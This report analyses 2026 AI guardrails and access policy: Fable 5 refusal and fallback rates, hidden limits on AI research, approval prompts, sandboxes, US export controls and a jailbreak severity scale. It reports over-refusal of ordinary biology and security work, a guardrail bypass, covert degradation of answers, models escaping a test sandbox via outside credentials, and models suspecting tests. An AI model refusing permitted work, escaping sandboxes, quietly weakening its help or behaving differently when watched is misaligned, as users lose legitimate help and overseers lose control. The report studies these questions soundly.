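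A guardrail that stops an agent partway through a task can also cause damage that refusing to answer a question could not. If the agent has already moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, somebody has to finish the move or undo it. If nobody is monitoring the agent, hours may pass before anyone notices.

### Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the model's guardrails triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests blocked could be far lower. If a typical session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about one request in 390. With 200 requests per session, it would be about one in 3,900.

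The 5% includes sessions in which the guardrails correctly stopped something harmful, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, although Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries at launch. The day after launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

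Anthropic justified launching with an imperfect biology classifier by saying that perfecting it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology.

### What outside testers found

Several organisations tested Fable 5 in June, and DeepLearning.AI gathered their results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on economically useful tasks, counted how often Fable 5 passed a task to Opus 4.8. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, did the same. Vals AI, which tests models on practical work, measured refusals by subject. Separately, a pseudonymous tester called seconds0 gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects.

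| Tester | Material | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| seconds0 | Exam questions, half of them in biology, chemistry or medicine | 36% |

These rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different amounts of science and security. None of them estimates how often an ordinary customer is blocked, but they do show which users were blocked often even though the average was low. In the exam test, Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance, but it gives no sign that the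 classifier was stricter on more dangerous subjects.

Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its cybersecurity questions, but Fable 5 answered all 15 of the exam questions on computer security. The most likely explanation is that the exam tested factual knowledge, while Vals AI's questions were closer to security work. If so, Fable 5 would discuss security with a defender but often would not do the work. The tests don't measure how many of the blocked tasks were purely defensive, which is what a security team would most want to know.

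Vals AI's results also show that a fallback model can recover most of the points lost to refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. Even if Fable 5 would have answered every question correctly without guardrails, the fallback recovered at least about 85% of the lost points. Across all of Vals AI's tests, refusals lowered the score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

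The fallback worked less well for agents. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but only 17.6% of those where its guardrails brought in Opus. The second group was probably not much harder, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the full set (24.0%) as on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone (23.8%). If so, switching models partway cut the pass rate by nearly a quarter. Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, which fits those two rates only if Opus took part in about 15% of the tasks rather than 35%, so the figures may come from different sets of tasks.

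The guardrails also made it harder for customers to find out what they were buying. Claude Code recorded switches to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days.

### The reductions since June

Anthropic has reported several improvements since the launch, each with a different baseline. All the figures in this table are its own.

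| Date in 2026 | Reported change | Compared with | What else to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June, Fable 5 | More false positives in coding and debugging (no figure) | The guardrails at launch | Anthropic had added a classifier against the bypass that Amazon found |
| 7 August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The guardrails at launch | At launch they blocked almost all biology |
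| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | The "previous safeguards" on Fable 5 | Anthropic also began to allow searches for software flaws |
| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks (60% in cyber, 40% in biology) | Fable 5.1 | Early testing in three of Anthropic's own products |

In August Anthropic described the 85% as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it called it a cut in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description fits what users got, since Anthropic still sends professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. The change therefore helps patients who have questions about a blood test, but hardly helps drug developers.

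To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement does not include how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking fewer requests overall.

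The baseline for Fable 5.1's cyber figure matters because Anthropic had tightened the guardrails on 30 June. If the "previous safeguards" were the stricter ones, some of the 60% only reversed that change. Another part came from Anthropic's decision to let customers look for flaws in source code. That policy change helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the classifier had become better at telling defenders from attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the 60% and the 85% together as features of the September release, although the biology change dated from August.

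The November figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which adds that Anthropic considers the new guardrails as robust as the old ones. Multiplying the successive cuts suggests Fable 5.2 blocks about 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and about 84% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5 did in August. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the cuts in different products and units. Anthropic has also not updated its figure of 5% of sessions, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still says the guardrails route many cyber and biology queries to less capable models.

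Comparing Fable with Mythos measures the loss in usefulness more directly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that write code, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. If the guardrails explain the whole gap, they prevent about one success in 12, even with Opus taking over the blocked tasks. Even with its guardrails, Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5, a weaker model that scored 52.3%.

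Customers may also have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for a request even if a biology classifier stops it before the model has written anything, to make probing the guardrail expensive. It does the same for distillation and frontier AI development, but not for cybersecurity, and says it charges in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes. A customer who uses the fallback also pays for Opus's answer.

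Customers can respond to guardrails by leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several providers, but Axios also called the interventions a major criticism among developers. When an honest user moves to a model with weaker guardrails, Anthropic loses a customer and nobody is safer.

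Moving to OpenAI would not necessarily help a security researcher. TecAdmin (2026), a technology website, reports that OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November with tighter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. Anthropic's guardrails loosened over the autumn while OpenAI's tightened, so a June ranking of the two companies would mislead a buyer in December.

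### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5's most disputed guardrail, a limit on AI research that Anthropic at first kept invisible, affected very few requests. It covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing the chips they run on.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the three methods that Anthropic listed for weakening the model's answers. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour), or use a small amount of extra training to make the model worse at these tasks. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

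Although these percentages are small, the limits could affect a large share of requests from the organisations concerned. That share would be at least 30% if they sent an average amount of traffic, but large AI developers probably send much more, which would make it smaller.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would restrain the developers most willing to break those terms.

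Researchers objected to weakening a model without telling its users. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", Understanding AI reported. It also reported that critics worried a secretly weakened model would give wrong results to academics who measure what models can do.

The second objection was that Anthropic should not decide who may do AI research. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the limits would hinder people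 developing AI to treat cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples were about training infrastructure and chips, so it is unclear how much the guardrail would have affected this work.

When Anthropic switched to a visible fallback, it explained that people can probe a visible guardrail, so it has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic said an invisible guardrail can be aimed more narrowly, so it could release one quickly with very few false positives.

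This is plausible, but a hidden limit would probably delay a competitor with good engineers more than stop it, because the engineers could run the code they received or compare the answers with another model's. An honest researcher with less money and no reason to be suspicious would be easier to fool.

Even if hidden guardrails make fewer mistakes than visible ones, each mistake wastes more time. Suppose a visible guardrail wrongly blocks ten researchers, and each loses five minutes before switching to another model. Together they lose 50 minutes. If a hidden guardrail wrongly weakens the answers one researcher gets, and she spends a week looking for a fault in her code, she loses about 40 hours.

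Anthropic's later experience weakens the case for keeping the guardrail secret. The guardrail was visible by September, yet Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic did not give the rates, and it had three months to improve the classifier, but it evidently did not have to block far more harmless requests in this category than in others once the guardrail was visible.

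Making the limit visible answered the first objection but not the second. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* objects to limits on competing AI even when users are told about them, and compares them to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival applications on Windows. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's safety argument, since a rival word processor poses no safety risk. But Anthropic has so far decided for itself how dangerous its competitors are and how much to hinder them.

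In November Anthropic tried a different method, limiting how much the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved during training at certain research tasks, including the design of language models and of the low-level code that runs on AI chips. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the result is roughly level with Opus 5.5 and that ordinary agentic coding did not suffer. The method uses no classifier to infer who is asking, so it produces no false positives in the usual sense, and researchers can learn the limit in advance. But everyone loses the ability, including vetted customers.

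### When guardrails add usefulness

The comparison so far in this section, between a model with guardrails and the same model without them, is partly artificial for Fable 5, because Anthropic was unwilling to sell the unguarded model to the public. With guardrails, Anthropic could offer everyone a Mythos-class model, and most sessions ran without any fallback. Even a biologist whose every question went to Opus 4.8 had roughly the same help as before the launch, provided her software used the fallback.

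The guardrails made the model far more useful than it would have been unreleased, but this is a gain only if the alternative was to withhold it. People who think Anthropic exaggerates *H* would not accept that baseline, because they believe it should have released the model with fewer guardrails.

Guardrails against an agent's own mistakes can be useful more directly, because they determine how long a person can leave the agent alone. Having to approve every action keeps the person at the desk, but with no approvals the agent may delete the wrong folder while they are away.

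#### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts take time to read. In the Codex figures from Trębacz and colleagues, a user would have had to read 720 prompts to find the seven actions that the automatic reviewer denied. At 20 seconds per prompt, that would take four hours. A user who read the first 50 carefully and approved the rest without looking would miss, on average, about 6.5 of the seven actions.

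Adding approval prompts can make an agent less safe, because each new prompt covers one more action but makes the user slightly less likely to read the others. If a developer requires approval for every harmless file edit, the user learns to click "yes" without reading and can approve a dangerous command the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people tire of approving an agent's actions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as beginners, though they also interrupted it more. They may have grown tired of the prompts or learned when to trust the agent. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure how carefully users read the prompts.

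#### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox reduces approval prompts because the agent can act freely inside it, and automatic review can handle most of the rest. In OpenAI's figures, the sandbox alone would have left 720 interruptions in every 10,000 actions, and automatic review cut them to three.

Interruptions compound over a long task, as false positives do, so reducing their rate helps the user a great deal. If requests for approval came independently, an agent that needed manual approval for 7.2% of its actions would have almost no chance of completing 200 actions without stopping for a person. With automatic review, it would have to stop for a person in only 0.03% of actions and would finish about 94% of tasks of that length unattended. Real requests cluster, and OpenAI's staff may give agents clearer instructions than most customers do, but the difference is large enough that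 it would remain even if these estimates were considerably wrong.

An agent with full access would finish even more of its tasks without stopping. The sandbox and reviewer are useful to people who would not risk granting full access, or who would otherwise face 14 prompts in every 200 actions. Someone already running an agent without restrictions would lose a little convenience by adding the sandbox and reviewer, but gain safety.

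How far people can rely on a sandbox depends on whether the agent stays inside it. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which was about the same rate as Opus 5.5.

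The test exaggerates the danger in ordinary work, where the sandbox is stronger and the agent can usually do its job without leaving it. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in five months suggests that training can make an agent much safer to run unsupervised. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

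## Government control over who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own access programmes, described so far, and decided whom to admit. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. It invited developers to let officials test models before release, barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first. Only the ban was legally binding.

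A developer that profits from a release may judge its own model too leniently, but officials can also misjudge a model or favour one company over another. It therefore matters what standard officials apply and whether outsiders can check how they applied it.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold.

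Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a developer has a covered model ready on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days, trusted partners could start on 1 October. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so ordinary customers cannot tell when they will get access. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of that draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others campaigned against it. Some people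 in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. But officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and ten days later they used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that officials did not choose as a trusted partner could not sue based on the order alone.

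Other parts of the order favour wider access. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. Prosecution doesn't restrict honest customers' access, but it comes after the harm and may not reach attackers abroad.

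Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the idea that it was voluntary a "continuing fiction". Both may be right, because developers can legally ignore the framework but may not feel free to if they need officials' goodwill. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet.

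### An unpublished framework

A White House official said that officials had finished the AI framework by the 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). But three sources said the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and it still had not done so by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

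Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered by the framework. That argument does not extend to the procedure, because publishing who may apply to be a trusted partner, how long a review takes and how to challenge a decision would not reveal how to attack anything.

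It is unclear who saw the framework before officials finished it. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts can be true if the final version differed from the draft. Companies that were not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

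The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public will not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are or the reasoning behind any result. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, added that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centres with government contracts and secure facilities assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

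Her proposal would keep the test questions secret while letting a second group of experts check the work. It would also take more time and money, though Liu thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have the staff and buildings.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

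The ban was aimed at foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic says the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report that they had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic disagreed with the decision from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported at the time that the company described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

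On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. Anthropic describes them as a set of US organisations, but *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes them as government organisations, so it is unclear how many private defenders regained the model that day. The article also quotes a letter to Anthropic from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying that negotiations had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, which also led to more false positives. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

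The government still had influence over access after the controls were removed. On the day it announced their removal, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their guardrails, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Anthropic says these commitments build on nearly two years of cooperation. But it announced them at the end of negotiations over a suspended product, so it is hard to say how voluntary they were.

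### Did the suspension prevent any harm?

Anthropic's main defence is about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. In its tests, all eight other models could write the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report, and several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the same flaws. If those results are right, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got everything in the Amazon report from Kimi, which the controls did not cover.

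The comparison leaves room for doubt because Anthropic does not explain how much help it gave the other models. If it pointed them to the right code, as Fort did when he tested cheaper models on Mythos Preview's discoveries, their task was easier than Fable 5's. The outputs in the report are also only a sample of what the bypass could have produced. If other models can match that sample, the bypass is less likely to have exposed something worse, but it still could have.

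Independent confirmation is limited. CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new guardrails favourably, but that is a different claim from the one about weaker models, and the public knows of CAISI's verdict through Anthropic. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the matter either. Officials waited for a new classifier, so they may have thought the original bypass was serious and the repair adequate.

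CAISI could help by publishing its findings. But officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was public, so publishing such results is possible.

Suspending the models on 12 June could still have been reasonable if officials did not yet know what other models could do, because a serious bypass in a model available worldwide can cause harm within days and a short suspension is reversible. But Anthropic's comparison needs only the report and ordinary access to rival models. Officials could have asked for that comparison before suspending the models, or within a day or two, and would then have had much less reason to keep an entire model offline for 19 days.

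The case also shows a problem with the executive order. Its text describes a classified process that measures how capable a model is, but doesn't mention the model's guardrails or what else people can already use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they would score the same on a test of raw capability, even though the public can do far less with Fable.

A fixed threshold would also go out of date quickly. Suppose the NSA had set it at the level of Mythos Preview in June. By August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for part of the Chrome browser. American developers in the framework would then be holding back models for review while a comparable one was freely available from a Chinese company that had no reason to take part. The NSA may raise its threshold as open-weight models improve, but outsiders can't tell because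 the threshold is classified.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before the release of GPT-5.6, the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source also said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

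The preview began on 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI described the participants as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and did not say how many there were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers first had to be "cleared" by the government. Sharing a list with officials gives them much less control than asking their permission. Roytburg and Nolan also report that OpenAI described supplying names and receiving feedback from the government. This feedback could amount to a veto if OpenAI always followed it, but no account establishes whether officials rejected anyone.

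The reason for the restriction is also disputed. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. By OpenAI's standard, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. However, OpenAI called it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Officials and OpenAI could therefore agree on the test results but disagree on whether they justified a restriction.

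OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". This is some evidence that outside review improved the release. But Altman did not list the changes in that report, and he has reason to be polite about the government because OpenAI needs its cooperation.

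Neither case followed the process in the June order, which officials had not finished building. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the commerce secretary is only consulted on the design of the tests and the framework. In practice, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and Lutnick took part in the talks with both companies.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

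Anthropic, Amazon and the government had no common way to describe how serious the June bypass was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks by four criteria, and soon afterwards published an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since issued version 1.0 of a very similar scheme for cyber misuse. This scheme scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

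| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The user gets about as much as from the model without guardrails |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it throughout | A novice can use it, and most of the work is automatic |
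| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use the jailbreak. The scheme combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it limits how high or low the rating can go.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score 0 for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things. The Forum would then leave it to a company's ordinary security procedures, however easy it was to use. If officials believed that the bypass gave access to much of Mythos 5's skill, they would score it 2 or 3 and treat it as an emergency. The scheme would have shown where the two sides disagreed, but someone would still have had to compare what the bypass unlocked with what weaker models could do. The developer is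 the obvious candidate because it knows the model best, but it also has the most to lose from a high score.

A jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. In an example from Anthropic, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, finding a particular software flaw before its disclosure would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it now would not help because ordinary scanners can detect it. Scoring this way keeps attention on new dangers, but it also means that a jailbreak's score can fall because another company has released a model with weak guardrails, even though the jailbreak is as harmful as before.

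The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scheme in the meantime. The scheme does not bind any government. It rates ways users get past guardrails, so it would not cover an agent that attacked a stranger's network without being asked.

### The European approach

The European Union publishes more of its standard and leaves the first decision to the developer. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) lists staged access among the mitigations a developer may choose when a model poses systemic risk. Examples include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring, and not offering the weights for download at first. The same list also includes filtering requests and training a model to refuse, so a developer can decide that guardrails are enough.

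Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Court of Justice can review the fine.

In Europe, a developer with a model like Mythos Preview would have to explain why its mitigations were sufficient, and the Commission could challenge the explanation. In the United States, the developer could ask the NSA whether the model crossed a threshold that the developer was not allowed to see. The European approach gives the developer a clearer idea of its duties and a route to court. However, the code has no numerical threshold at which staged access becomes compulsory, so much still depends on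 the developer's judgement and the Commission's willingness to question it.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on monitoring and auditing advanced systems. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. Officials later met the signatories to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

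These controls mainly address agents that exceed their instructions, for example by accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The published milestones don't cover who may use a model or how officials choose trusted partners, so the accord leaves the questions from June unanswered.

The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors need records of how models changed over time and what the models did after release. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that hires and pays them, though financial auditors work under the same arrangement.

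NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency on guidance, also voluntary, for incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the ten practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

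### Accountability, favouritism and foreign users

The best argument for government control is that developers should not be the only judges of their own products. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can question officials, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. But the public can hold officials to account only for decisions it can see. On present evidence, outsiders know more about Anthropic's criteria for vetted users, which it publishes, than about the government's criteria for trusted partners.

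A government could also hold competing developers to the same standard. Without a shared standard, a cautious developer may lose customers to a careless one, which gives all developers a reason to be less careful. On 30 June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. That same month, however, the government treated two models of roughly similar ability quite differently.

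| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export controls after release | A request before release |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, according to OpenAI |
| Reported reason | A bypass of Fable 5's guardrails | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who could use the models | Nobody at first, then some US organisations | A small group known to the government |
| Time until general access | 19 days (Fable 5 only) | 13 days |

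The difference does not prove favouritism. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 publicly when officials learned of the bypass, while OpenAI had not launched its model and could agree to wait. Axios' source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before Anthropic's suspension, but Anthropic says it too had worked closely with the government for ten weeks. Without published criteria, neither company can show that it was treated worse than the other, and officials cannot show that they were fair.

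Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called this a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who said it had no consistent rules. A formal licence would impose more paperwork, but it would normally come with criteria, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. The order deliberately created no licence, to protect developers from regulation, but in the two June cases this left them exposed to government pressure without any of those safeguards.

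The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. A security company that gets a model a month before its competitors can find flaws for its customers that the others cannot, and Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of partners could significantly affect competition. The published criteria that Liu proposes would help more here than a shorter review period, because firms could see what they lacked and try to qualify.

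Foreign users have the strongest complaint, because nationality is a poor guide to what somebody will do with a model. The June controls barred a nurse in a London hospital and an Anthropic engineer without US citizenship. They did not bar an American extortionist, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A government may have good reason to keep a capability from a hostile state's intelligence service, but an order that covers every foreigner sends allied hospitals and banks to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

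The arrangement may also deter foreign developers. Ropes & Gray points out that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country. Using independent American assessors would not remove those concerns, but testing with other governments might reduce them. British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. If they did the same with the next covered American model and published a summary, allied governments would have better evidence than the American government's word on whether their citizens could safely use it.
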